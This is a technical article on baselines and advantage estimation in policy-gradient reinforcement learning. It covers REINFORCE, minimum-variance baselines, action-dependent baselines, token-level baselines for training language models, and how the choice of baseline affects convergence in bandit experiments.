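# Baselines and advantage estimation in policy-gradient and preference-based learning

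## Raw scores, baselines and advantages

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score, and changes to score higher. A baseline is a reference value that the training program subtracts from a score before using it to change the system. The difference estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action was than what the system does on average in the same situation. Training makes the action more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. Baselines are a standard part of policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms that developers use to train language models on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers.

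Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent interacting with an environment. The agent's policy picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and a reward function measures how good the action was in that state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many algorithms do this indirectly, by learning how valuable each action is and then choosing the most valuable one. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explored a more direct method. Their policy is a function with its own parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and training moves those parameters along the gradient of the expected reward.

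### One training step

In a system that answers questions, the policy is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a given question. A training step begins when the program draws one answer at random from this distribution. A grader then gives the answer a number, called the raw score or reward. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule, such as checking the result against an answer key, or another model.

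The program next computes the gradient of the sampled answer's log-probability. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the answer's probability changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient makes the answer more likely, and moving them in the opposite direction makes it less likely. The score determines the direction and size of the move. In practice, the program averages the moves for many sampled answers before it changes the parameters.

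The only feedback in this procedure is a score for each answer the policy samples, and the right answer is never supplied. The sampling therefore has to be random, because if the policy always gave the same answer, there would be no evidence that a different one scores higher.

### The REINFORCE update

The standard form of this step comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a single parameter w, the change after one sampled answer is

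Δw = α · (r − b) · ∂ ln g / ∂w

Here Δw is the change in the parameter, and the learning rate α is a small nonnegative number that sets the step size. The raw score is r and the baseline is b. The function g gives the probability of the sampled answer, so the last factor is the log-probability gradient for this one parameter. Williams called that factor the "characteristic eligibility" and named the whole class of algorithms REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The "offset reinforcement" is r − b.

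Later authors usually write the same rule for all the parameters at once:

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

θ is the full set of parameters, πθ(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇θ is the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter.

One of Williams's own examples is small enough to work by hand. Let the policy have one parameter w and two possible answers, yes and no, with the probability of yes equal to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). The log-probability gradient then comes out as 1 − p when the sampled answer is yes and −p when it is no. Start at w = 0, so that p = 0.5, set α to 0.1, and suppose that the policy answers yes and scores 0.7. With a baseline of zero the parameter changes by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035, and the probability of yes climbs to about 0.509. With a baseline of 0.8 the change is 0.1 × (−0.1) × 0.5 = −0.005, and the probability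 of yes slips to about 0.499. The answer and its score are the same in both cases, and the lesson is the opposite. (The gradient also depends on how surprising the answer was. At p = 0.1 a sampled yes has a gradient of 0.9, at p = 0.9 only 0.1, so a rare answer moves the parameter much further than a routine one with the same score.)

Williams allowed b to depend on the question and on earlier experience, but required that, once those are fixed, it be statistically independent of the answer just sampled. He proved that under this condition the average update never points in a direction that lowers the expected score, and that if every parameter has the same learning rate α, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of the expected score. The theorem holds for every permitted baseline, including zero, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

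### Return, state value and advantage

So far each answer has been one action with one score. Many tasks require several actions in a row, with rewards arriving along the way or only at the end. The definitions below cover both cases.

The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The sum excludes rewards from before step t because an action at step t cannot change them.

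The state value V(s) is the average return that the current policy obtains from situation s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return if the policy first takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the Q values, weighted by each action's probability under the policy, so the advantages in any one situation average to zero with the same weights. Unless all the actions are equally good, some are above the policy's average and some are below it. Advantages also depend on the current policy. As training raises V(s), an answer's advantage can change from positive to negative even though its score stays the same.

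A program cannot observe A(s, a) directly, because V and Q are averages over everything the policy might do. It has only one sampled return and a baseline. In *Lecture 3* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert describes the difference G_t − b(s_t) as an advantage estimate, and much of the literature calls it "the advantage". The estimate can differ from the true advantage because the sampled return is a single draw from a distribution whose average is Q, and because the baseline used in place of V may be too high or too low.

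How much each of these contributes depends on what counts as an action. If the action is a whole answer and the grader always gives the same answer the same score, the raw score is exactly Q, and the baseline is the only source of error. If the action is a single word near the start of the answer, Q averages over every way the answer might continue, but the program has seen only one of them. A good opening followed by a blunder therefore gets a low return, and so a low estimate.

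### The same score on an easy and a hard prompt

Suppose a language model gives four answers to an easy prompt and four to a hard one, and a grader scores each answer between 0 and 1. The baseline for each prompt is the mean of its four scores.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, raw score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.825 |
| Easy prompt, score minus mean | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.075 | −0.125 | 0 |
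| Hard prompt, raw score | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hard prompt, score minus mean | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

One answer to each prompt scored 0.7. On the easy prompt, that answer is the worst of the four and 0.125 below the mean, so the update makes it less likely. The 0.7 answer to the hard prompt becomes more likely, with the largest multiplier of all eight answers, because it is by far the best in its group at 0.4 above the mean. The update also makes the easy prompt's 0.8 answer less likely, although it scored higher than every answer to the hard prompt.

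With a baseline of zero, the two answers that scored 0.7 would have the same multiplier, as would any two answers with equal scores, whatever their prompts. All eight multipliers would be positive, and the weakest answer to the easy prompt would have a multiplier 3.5 times that of an answer that scored 0.2 on the hard one. Lambert attributes this to the raw return, which reflects both how favourable the situation was and how well the system acted in it, so a strong answer to a hard prompt can earn about as much as a weak answer to an easy one. All four answers to the easy prompt scored at least 0.7, so only the remaining 0.2 or less of each score distinguishes them.

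These are estimates from a small sample of four answers. If the model had given a fifth answer to the easy prompt and scored 0.2, the mean would have dropped to 0.7 and the estimate for the fourth answer would have risen from −0.125 to zero, although its true advantage would have stayed the same. Each mean also includes the score of the answer being evaluated, which violates Williams's condition on b. With four answers per prompt, this only shrinks every estimate by a quarter, compared with using the mean of the other three.

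### Prompts, tokens and a score at the end

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one. Lambert describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. One episode runs from the prompt to the end of the answer. The reward, from a reward model or an automatic checker, normally comes at the end, and γ is typically 1, so there is no discounting.

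One can also treat the whole answer as a single action, with the prompt as the only situation. The two descriptions are closer than they look. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(answer | prompt) = Σ_t log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. Updating on the whole answer is therefore equivalent to updating token by token, unless the tokens' gradients are multiplied by different advantages.

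With one score at the end and γ = 1, every token in the answer has the same return, namely the final score. If the baseline is one number per prompt, every token also has the same advantage estimate. An answer of 300 tokens that scores 0.7 on the hard prompt passes +0.4 to all 300, among them any false start that the model later corrected. (Training on human preferences often adds a small penalty at each token for drifting from the model's starting point, which makes the returns slightly unequal.)

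Williams had already analysed this arrangement, which he called episodic REINFORCE, where a network runs for k time steps and then receives a single score. The update multiplies r − b by the sum of the k gradients, and its average still follows the gradient of the expected score. He reported that it was especially slow in practice, which he found unsurprising because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the past steps. A baseline that predicts the final score from the partial answer changes from token to token, so it can assign different credit to different steps, but it requires training a predictor.

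### Early history

Comparing a reward with the one past experience predicts is a practice older than the word "baseline". Williams credits it, under the name reinforcement comparison, to Sutton's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). In the common version that Williams describes, the program subtracts from each new score a running average of past scores, weighted toward recent ones. Sutton had tried a number of algorithms on small tasks in which a single unit chose between two outputs, and by Williams's account REINFORCE combined with reinforcement comparison beat all the others. Williams showed that the running average is one of many permitted choices of b. The word "advantage" comes from *Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993), a technical report from a United States Air Force laboratory. Baird was trying to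 fix a problem with Q-learning, which learns Q values and picks the action with the highest. In many control problems, one wrong action in a long sequence barely changes the total reward, so Q values are close together within a state but differ widely between distant states. A small error in the learned function is then enough to change which action is picked. Baird's solution was to store the value of the state separately from the relative merit of each action. In his simulations of a simple control problem with noise or short time steps, this method learned more than 100,000 times as fast as Q-learning. Baird measured each action against the best one available, whereas current usage measures it against the policy's average. He also divided by the length of the time step so that the differences would not vanish as the steps grew shorter. Under his definition, a fully learned advantage is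 never positive. If the four answers to the hard prompt were the only ones possible, the one that scored 0.7 would have an advantage of zero and the other three would have negative advantages.

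## Why a baseline keeps the average gradient and reduces its variance

Each sampled answer gives one noisy estimate of the gradient of the expected score. Williams proved that no permitted baseline changes the average of these estimates. The proof is short and shows why only some baselines are permitted.

### The subtracted term averages to zero

For a fixed situation s, let g(a) denote ∇θ log π(a | s), the gradient of the log-probability of action a. The update for a sampled action is (r − b) · g(a), which equals r · g(a) − b · g(a). For the baseline to keep the average gradient, b · g(a) must average to zero over actions sampled from the policy.

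The derivative of a logarithm gives g(a) = ∇θ π(a | s) / π(a | s). Averaging over actions multiplies each g(a) by its probability, which cancels the denominator:

Σ_a π(a | s) · g(a) = Σ_a ∇θ π(a | s) = ∇θ Σ_a π(a | s) = ∇θ 1 = 0

The action probabilities sum to 1 for every setting of the parameters, so their gradients sum to zero. If the baseline b is the same for every action, it factors out of the sum and adds nothing to the average gradient.

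Only that last step involves b, and it is why Williams requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled action, given the situation. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that the baseline may still be random, and may depend on the scores of other answers to the same prompt, since the program samples those separately. For a token in the middle of an answer, the baseline may also use the earlier tokens, and so change from position to position, but it may not use the token under evaluation or anything after it. (Independence is slightly more than the proof needs, because b · g(a) can average to zero by coincidence, but one can check independence without computing anything.) The group mean violates this condition because it includes the answer's own score. In the extreme case, where each answer's own score is its baseline, r − b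 is always zero and the policy never changes.

Baselines other than the average reward also leave the average gradient unchanged, though even specialists could miss this. In 1998, Marbach and Tsitsiklis subtracted the average reward and wrote that any other baseline would bias the gradient in proportion to its distance from that average. Weaver and Tao (2013) pointed out in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a conference in 2001, that the constant of proportionality is zero because it is a sum of terms like the one above.

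### The policy gradient as a covariance

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Because g averages to zero, the second term drops out:

Cov(r, g) = E[r · g] − E[r] · E[g] = E[r · g]

E stands for the average over the policy's own actions in situation s, and the right-hand side is the policy gradient for that situation. On average, a parameter therefore goes up if increasing it would favour answers that tend to score higher than the rest. Subtracting a baseline shifts every raw score in that situation by the same amount, just as adding 100 would, so it doesn't change the covariance. Han and Hu base their analysis on this covariance interpretation, mainly for data from another policy, where such shifts can change the result of the usual formula.

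Covariance also shows why it helps to subtract a term with an expected value of zero. In a finite batch, g does not average exactly to zero. If it happens to average 0.1 for some parameter, a constant 100 in the scores adds 10 of noise to that parameter's estimated gradient.

### The variance is a quadratic in the baseline

Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate. It reduces the noise in an estimate of an average by subtracting a related quantity whose average is known. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat baselines as control variates and compute the best one.

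The gradient has many entries, so its variance here means the sum of the variances of the entries. Any variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

Var = E[(r − b)² · ‖g‖²] − ‖E[r · g]‖²

where ‖g‖² is the squared norm of g, the sum of its squared entries. The second term does not contain b, by the proof above. The first one expands to

E[r² · ‖g‖²] − 2b · E[r · ‖g‖²] + b² · E[‖g‖²]

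This is a parabola in b that opens upward. Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum-variance baseline:

b* = E[r · ‖g‖²] / E[‖g‖²]

It is a mean of the raw scores in which each score counts in proportion to the squared norm of its log-probability gradient. With b* in hand, the variance for any other baseline takes a simple form:

Var(b) = Var(b*) + E[‖g‖²] · (b − b*)²

A baseline that is above b* by some amount adds as much variance as one that is below b* by the same amount. If b is further from b* than zero is, the variance is higher than with no baseline. Greensmith and colleagues prove these results both for a baseline that varies with the situation and for a single constant, where the averages also run over situations.

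### A case with two actions

Take Williams's one-parameter policy again, and suppose that it now picks an action scoring 11 with probability 0.8 and an action scoring 10 with probability 0.2. The log-probability gradient is 0.2 for the first action and −0.8 for the second. The state value is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.8. The squared gradients are 0.04 and 0.64, so

b* = (0.8 × 0.04 × 11 + 0.2 × 0.64 × 10) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 1.632 / 0.16 = 10.2

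| Baseline | Estimate if the action scores 11 | Estimate if the action scores 10 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | −8 | 0.16 | 16.65 |
| 25 | −2.8 | 12 | 0.16 | 35.05 |
| 10.8 (state value) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| 10.2 (b*) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Every row has the same mean. Without a baseline, the two possible estimates are 2.2 and −8, which nearly cancel in the average, leaving the true gradient of 0.16. Reducing the standard error of the average to a tenth of the true gradient takes about 65,000 sampled actions with no baseline, 225 with the state value as the baseline, and only one with b*.

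The variance reaches exactly zero only because the example is so small. A single number, b, can make two estimates equal, but it generally cannot make all the estimates equal when there are three actions or when the gradient has thousands of entries. No baseline removes the noise of a grader that scores the same answer differently each time.

For two actions and one parameter, b* is the average score with the probabilities swapped, 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 10. Weaver and Tao credit this formula to Dayan, who derived it in 1990 and found in experiments that it did better than the average reward Sutton had proposed.

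### Why the best baseline is not the state value

The state value weights each score by how often the policy earns it. The minimum-variance baseline, b*, multiplies that weight by the squared gradient norm, and rare actions have large gradients. In the example, the squared gradient for the 10 is 16 times that for the 11, so the same size of r − b makes the squared gradient estimate 16 times as large, and b* is close to 10. The two baselines would be equal if the policy picked each action half the time, and would swap values if it picked the 11 with probability 0.2, giving a state value of 10.2 and a b* of 10.8.

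In general the gap is

b* − V = Cov(r, ‖g‖²) / E[‖g‖²]

so the two agree whenever raw scores are uncorrelated with squared gradient norms, a condition that the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also derives. A policy that has already learned something usually favours the better actions, which leaves the low scores with the large gradients and puts b* below V.

However, r − b* is a poor estimate of the advantage. The true advantages in the example are +0.2 and −0.8, while subtracting 10.2 gives +0.8 and −0.2. Both estimates are 0.6 too high, and the errors cancel only when they are multiplied by g and averaged over actions. V is the better baseline for judging how good an action was.

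Weaver and Tao studied a system that runs indefinitely and earns a reward at every step. They proved that the best constant to subtract from each reward approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In their test on a three-state system, with 300 gradient estimates for each pair of baseline and discount factor, the best constant rose from about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 to very near the average at γ = 0.99. This is consistent with Greensmith and colleagues' finding that the average can be suboptimal. In Weaver and Tao's formula, the gap between the best constant and the average reward shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, but a discounted return adds up the equivalent of 1/(1 − γ) rewards, so the gap in the return can stay the same size. The theorem does not show that the plain mean is close to the best baseline for a language model that gets one score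 at the end of an answer.

How much this matters in practice is a separate question. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, report that the optimal baseline can be arbitrarily better than the state value, but that the state value usually reduces the variance about as much. The two-action case shows how both can be true. V removes 99.65 percent of the original variance, and b* is infinitely better only on the sliver that is left. (Nor does lower variance guarantee a better final policy, since the baseline also affects which answers the policy goes on to sample.)

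A critic trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the score learns to predict V. If the program multiplies each squared difference by ‖g‖², the critic learns b* instead. Greensmith and colleagues built an algorithm on this weighted error and reported performance gains in preliminary simulations. The weight is hard to compute for large models because training software normally computes the gradient of a whole batch in one pass. Computing the squared norm for each answer would require many more passes, and computing it for each token would require more still.

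### Baselines that depend on the action

The proof rules out a baseline φ(s, a) that changes with the action, unless the program adds something back. The subtracted term now averages to

Σ_a π(a | s) · φ(s, a) · g(a) = ∇θ E[φ(s, a)]

where the gradient acts on the policy's probabilities and φ stays fixed. This is usually not zero, so the corrected estimate is

(r − φ(s, a)) · g(a) + ∇θ E[φ(s, a)]

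In the two-action case, let φ be 11 for the first action and 10 for the second. The first term is then zero whichever action the program samples, and the correction is the derivative of 11p + 10(1 − p) with respect to w. That derivative is p(1 − p) = 0.16, which is the exact gradient, with no variance. Without the correction, the estimate would always be zero and the policy would learn nothing. However, choosing this φ requires knowing the scores of both actions before the program samples either one.

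In 2017 and 2018 several research groups proposed learned baselines of this kind for simulated robots and reported large gains. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, asked where the gains came from. They split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts, due to which situations the program visits, which action it tries in each, and how events unfold afterwards. Only the part due to the choice of action depends on φ, and a perfect φ, equal to Q(s, a), removes that part completely. An action-dependent baseline can therefore reduce the variance further than an ordinary one by at most the action variance that the ordinary one leaves.

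They first measured this on a simple task, moving a point mass in two dimensions, where they could compute the terms almost exactly. A state-value baseline removed most of the action variance, and what remained was much smaller than the variance from later events. Later events also dominated on Humanoid and HalfCheetah, two standard simulated bodies, when they used plain discounted returns. When they instead used an advantage estimate that blends observed rewards with a critic's predictions, the later-event variance fell, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one did not. Learned baselines with and without the action had similar variance, far above that of the perfect versions, so errors in learning the baseline added much more variance than leaving out the action did.

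This left the earlier results unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues read the published code. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the first term of the estimate by the standard deviation of the batch but left the correction term undivided. This mismatch biased the estimate. Over ten random seeds, the biased version beat TRPO, a standard method that limits the size of each policy update, on both simulated bodies. When both terms were divided, Q-Prop performed about the same as TRPO.

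A second method, Stein control variates, was reported to reduce variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues traced these reductions to a poorly trained value function, since adding an ordinary state-dependent baseline to the same code reduced the variance by a comparable amount. That code also fitted the baseline to the current batch before using it on that batch, which lets each action's own outcome affect its baseline. A flexible enough network can fit the batch perfectly and shrink every r − b to zero. The biased version did best on Humanoid and was unstable on HalfCheetah, while the unbiased versions with and without action dependence performed alike. The third method, LAX, had two serious errors in its code for these tasks, and after correction it showed no improvement over a state-dependent baseline.

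Tucker and colleagues improved the state value function by accounting for the time left in each episode, which most value functions ignored even though the benchmark episodes have a fixed length. The resulting method outperformed TRPO with either kind of extra baseline.

They limit the conclusion to tasks like these, and expect action-dependent baselines to do better where a single action decides most of the return, such as a step off a cliff. A language model's answer is an extreme case when the whole answer is treated as one action and graded by a fixed rule, because nothing random happens after the action. Here φ could remove a lot of variance, but it would have to predict the score of a particular answer, and the correction term would need an average over all the answers the model might write.

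### The Optimal Token Baseline

Recent work on language models has returned to the weighted mean b* and looked for substitutes for the squared gradient norm that are easier to compute. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) uses the length of the answer as the weight. If a 100-token answer scores 1 and a 300-token answer scores 0, the baseline is 0.25, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.5.

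Li, Xu and colleagues (February 2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, reject length as a substitute. They found that answers of equal length differ widely in gradient norm, and that longer answers within a group can have smaller norms. They also object to using one baseline for a whole answer. They are concerned with training collapse, in which a model improves for hundreds of steps, then the gradient norm suddenly surges and performance drops. They attribute the surge to variance that builds up over long answers.

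Their baseline has a separate value at each token position t:

B_t = E[G_t · W_t] / E[W_t]

G_t is the return from token t onward, and W_t is the sum of the squared gradient norms of tokens 1 to t. This baseline is b* with the running total W_t as the weight, so it changes from token to token, and tokens in the same answer can have different advantages even though they share one score.

To avoid computing a gradient for every token, Li and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the logits, the numbers that the network outputs for each word in its vocabulary just before it converts them into probabilities. Its squared norm needs only those probabilities:

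w_t = 1 − 2π(y_t) + Σ_v π(v)²

Here y_t is the sampled token and v runs over the vocabulary. With two tokens at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, w is 0.08 for the common token and 1.28 for the rare one. The ratio is 16 to 1, the same as in the example above, so the shortcut gives a baseline of exactly 10.2. For the last layer of a real network, the true gradient norm is nearly proportional to the logit gradient norm, because the network normalises the layer's input to roughly constant size. For the other layers, this proportionality is an assumption.

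The word "optimal" also depends on further assumptions. The exact minimum-variance baseline for a token involves the inner products between its gradient and the gradients of all the other tokens, and storing those gradients is impractical. Li and colleagues assume that the gradients within an answer tend to point the same way, which lets them replace the inner products with a sum of squared norms. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the proof that baselines are valid, because the next token's gradient averages to zero given the earlier tokens, so its inner product with any earlier gradient also averages to zero rather than to a positive number. They then assume that the remaining squared norms are about equal for all answers to a prompt, although their plots show answers overtaking one another in accumulated norm. The formula minimises the resulting simplified objective, but only measurement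 can show whether it minimises the variance of the actual gradient, and their variance estimates use the same logit shortcut that supplies the weights.

The case for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems in a single turn, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them while running Python code over up to five turns. They checked the final answers with a rule and used a group of 16 answers for each prompt. The table gives the best scores on AIME 2025, an American school competition, and MATH500 that each method reached during training. Each score is an average over 32 attempts per problem.

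| Method | AIME 2025, single turn | MATH500, single turn | AIME 2025, with Python | MATH500, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.31 | 90.50 | 18.54 | 76.88 |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 24.38 | 90.56 | 20.10 | 76.06 |
| Length-weighted baseline | 27.29 | 93.31 | 20.83 | 76.94 |
| b* for the whole answer | 30.10 | 90.75 | 21.15 | 75.69 |
| SimpleTIR (discards invalid runs) | – | – | 26.67 | 82.25 |
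| Optimal Token Baseline | 30.31 | 93.43 | 28.13 | 84.69 |

In the single-turn tests, the method leads its nearest rival by only 0.21 points on AIME 2025 and 0.12 on MATH500. With Python, it leads the whole-answer b* by 7 points on AIME 2025. This comparison is more informative because both baselines use the same logit shortcut and differ mainly in whether the baseline changes from token to token. When Li and colleagues replaced the shortcut with answer length, training collapsed early with both baselines. With the shortcut, the whole-answer version lasted longer before collapsing, while the token version stayed stable, including with answers of up to 16,000 tokens and with ten turns of tool use.

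They also report that groups of 4 answers performed about as well as groups of 32, which cut the total number of generated tokens by 66 percent in the single-turn setting and 68 percent with Python. But the method departs furthest from the condition on b when groups are small. The program estimates B_t from the group itself, so each answer's score enters its own baseline. Li and colleagues accept the resulting bias, which shrinks as 1/N for a group of N, because the plain group mean is biased too. However, the plain mean shrinks every estimate by the same factor, which amounts to a smaller learning rate, while a weighted mean shrinks each answer's estimate by that answer's share of the total weight. Suppose three of four answers open with the common token from the example and one opens with the rare token. At that first position the rare answer carries 84 percent of the weight, so its estimate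 shrinks by 84 percent, and each of the others shrinks by about 5 percent. The shares may even out as the norms accumulate over hundreds of tokens, but at the start of an answer the bias falls mostly on unusual choices.

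## How the baseline changes the course of learning

A proof about the average gradient covers only a single update. Training makes thousands of updates, and each one changes which actions the policy samples next. Two baselines can therefore lead to different policies even when their gradient estimates have the same mean and variance.

### Same mean and variance, opposite typical steps

Suppose Williams's one-parameter policy picks an action scoring 1 with probability 0.2 and an action scoring 0 with probability 0.8. The minimum-variance baseline is then 0.8. The table compares baselines 1.8 below and 1.8 above that value.

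| Baseline | Estimate if the action scores 1 (probability 0.2) | Estimate if the action scores 0 (probability 0.8) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.6 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 2.6 | −1.28 | +0.52 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

With the low baseline, both scores are above it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever action it just tried. Four times out of five that is the worse action, and the parameter moves a little in the wrong direction. An occasional large step in the right direction makes up for this on average. With the high baseline, both scores are below it, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat the action it just tried, which is an improvement four times out of five.

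With a low baseline, the large corrective step may never come. Each small step in the wrong direction makes the better action less likely, and a run of bad luck can leave the policy almost never sampling it. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call the effect of a low baseline committal behaviour and that of a high one non-committal behaviour. They track both behaviours with the policy's entropy, −Σ_a π(a) log π(a), which is zero if the policy always picks the same action and largest if it picks all actions equally often.

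### The natural policy gradient

Most of their results concern the natural policy gradient, which Kakade proposed in the early 2000s. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters move, but the same movement can change the policy a lot or hardly at all. Raising w by 1 takes the one-parameter policy from 0.5 to 0.73 when w starts at 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.998 when w starts at 5. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, E[g · gᵀ], which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to each parameter.

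The result is simple for a softmax policy, which has one parameter θ_a per action and picks each action with probability proportional to e^(θ_a). After the policy samples action a, the update is

Δθ_a = α · (r − b) / π(a)

and the other parameters stay where they are. When the policy picks one action almost every time, the ordinary gradient for that action is close to zero. The natural gradient still moves its parameter by at least α times the gap between score and baseline. With exact gradients this makes learning much faster, but with sampled actions it also lets the policy commit to a wrong action much faster.

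### Chung and colleagues' bandits

A bandit is a task with a single situation and a few actions, called "arms". Chung and colleagues began with three arms that always score 1, 0.7 and 0, respectively. They started with a poor policy that picked the best arm 0.6 percent of the time, the middle arm 12 percent and the worst arm 88 percent. They ran the natural gradient 15 times with each of four baselines.

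With a baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance one, the policy quickly became nearly deterministic, and in some runs it settled on the 0.7 arm. With a baseline 0.5 above the minimum-variance one, which gives the same variance as the low baseline, every run reached the best arm, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended at the 0.7 arm. With the state value V as the baseline, every run reached the best arm, but in a repeat with 40 runs per baseline, learning with V was so slow that the policy was trained for twice as many steps. The results depended heavily on the starting policy. From a uniform policy, V and the minimum-variance baseline both did very well, and only the low baseline failed in some runs.

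A policy can get stuck on the wrong arm of a two-armed bandit with scores of 1 and 0. Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1 and ran the natural gradient 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the wrong arm in 5, 14 and 22 percent of the runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. The wrong arm's score of 0 is 1 above the baseline, so each pick makes that arm more likely. The better arm's probability falls exponentially for as long as the policy keeps picking the wrong one. If that probability started at 1/4 and halved after every wrong pick, the chance of never picking the better arm again would be (3/4) · (7/8) · (15/16) · …, or about 58 percent. Chung and colleagues proved that for any fixed negative baseline, the chance of picking the wrong arm forever is above zero.

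Reducing the variance would solve the problem in this bandit. The minimum-variance baseline is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the better arm, and it makes both updates equal to +α. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 also works, since the parameter then moves towards the better arm whichever arm the policy picks. But variance alone does not predict the outcome, because a baseline more than 1 below the minimum-variance one can trap the policy, while one the same distance above it cannot. With the higher baseline, the parameter eventually passes any threshold, although it may fall back again.

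### When the minimum-variance baseline fails

Their main theorem is that, for some three-armed bandit, the natural gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive chance of converging to the wrong arm, while a different baseline with higher variance converges to the best arm with probability 1. The bandit with scores of 1, 0.7 and 0 is an example. Suppose the policy has come to pick the 0.7 arm 98 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent. The minimum-variance baseline for the natural gradient weights each arm's score by the inverse of its probability, 1/π(a), so the two rare arms get almost all the weight and the baseline is near 0.5.

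| Baseline | Value | 0.7 minus the baseline | Variance of the natural gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below minimum-variance | 0.00 | +0.70 | 66.3 |
| Minimum-variance | 0.50 | +0.20 | 32.8 |
| State value | 0.696 | +0.004 | 37.9 |
| Between the two best scores | 0.85 | −0.15 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 above minimum-variance | 1.00 | −0.30 | 66.3 |

The minimum-variance baseline is below 0.7, so each time the policy picks the middle arm, it commits to it further. Chung and colleagues call any value between the best score and the second-best one a "gap baseline". With a gap baseline, picking the best arm makes it more likely, and picking any other arm makes that arm less likely, which leaves more probability for the best one. Every step is therefore in the right direction, despite the higher variance. (Setting such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two best arms score, which is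 most of what the policy is supposed to find out.)

The baseline can affect whether learning converges to the best arm because the policy being updated also chooses the actions it learns from. If a separate policy chooses the actions and keeps trying all of them often enough, and each update is reweighted to correct for the difference between the two policies, the natural gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline.

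They had no theorem for tasks with several steps, so they ran an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms. The rooms next to the start had goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room had a goal worth 1. They computed exact action values and averaged the results of 50 runs per baseline. The policy's entropy fell faster with lower baselines. When the baseline was the minimum-variance baseline minus 1, the policy got stuck without reaching any goal. Higher baselines led to higher returns, but these were still below the best possible return.

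### Why the state value keeps the policy exploring

V was slow but reliable on the three arms, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why. It proves that the natural gradient with V as its baseline converges to the best action with probability 1. The expected gap between the policy's average score and the best score is O(1/t), meaning that after t steps it is at most a constant divided by t. Without a baseline, and with all scores positive, the same method has a positive probability of converging to a worse action. Using no baseline is equivalent to using a baseline of zero, which is committal here because it is below every score.

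Lower variance cannot explain this difference. The natural gradient divides by π(a), so its variance grows without limit, with or without V, as the policy becomes nearly deterministic and some action becomes very rare.

Mei and colleagues instead credit V with making the updates less aggressive. They ask what happens if the policy happens to pick the same action a at every step. Without a baseline, θ_a grows in proportion to t, and the probability left for all the other actions shrinks exponentially. With V, the updates fade as the policy commits. If scores are between 0 and 1, then

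r(a) − V ≤ 1 − π(a)

because a policy that almost always picks a has an average score close to a's own score. This is why V reinforces the middle arm by only 0.004 in the table above. The parameter θ_a then grows only like log t, and the probability left for the other actions shrinks no faster than 1/t.

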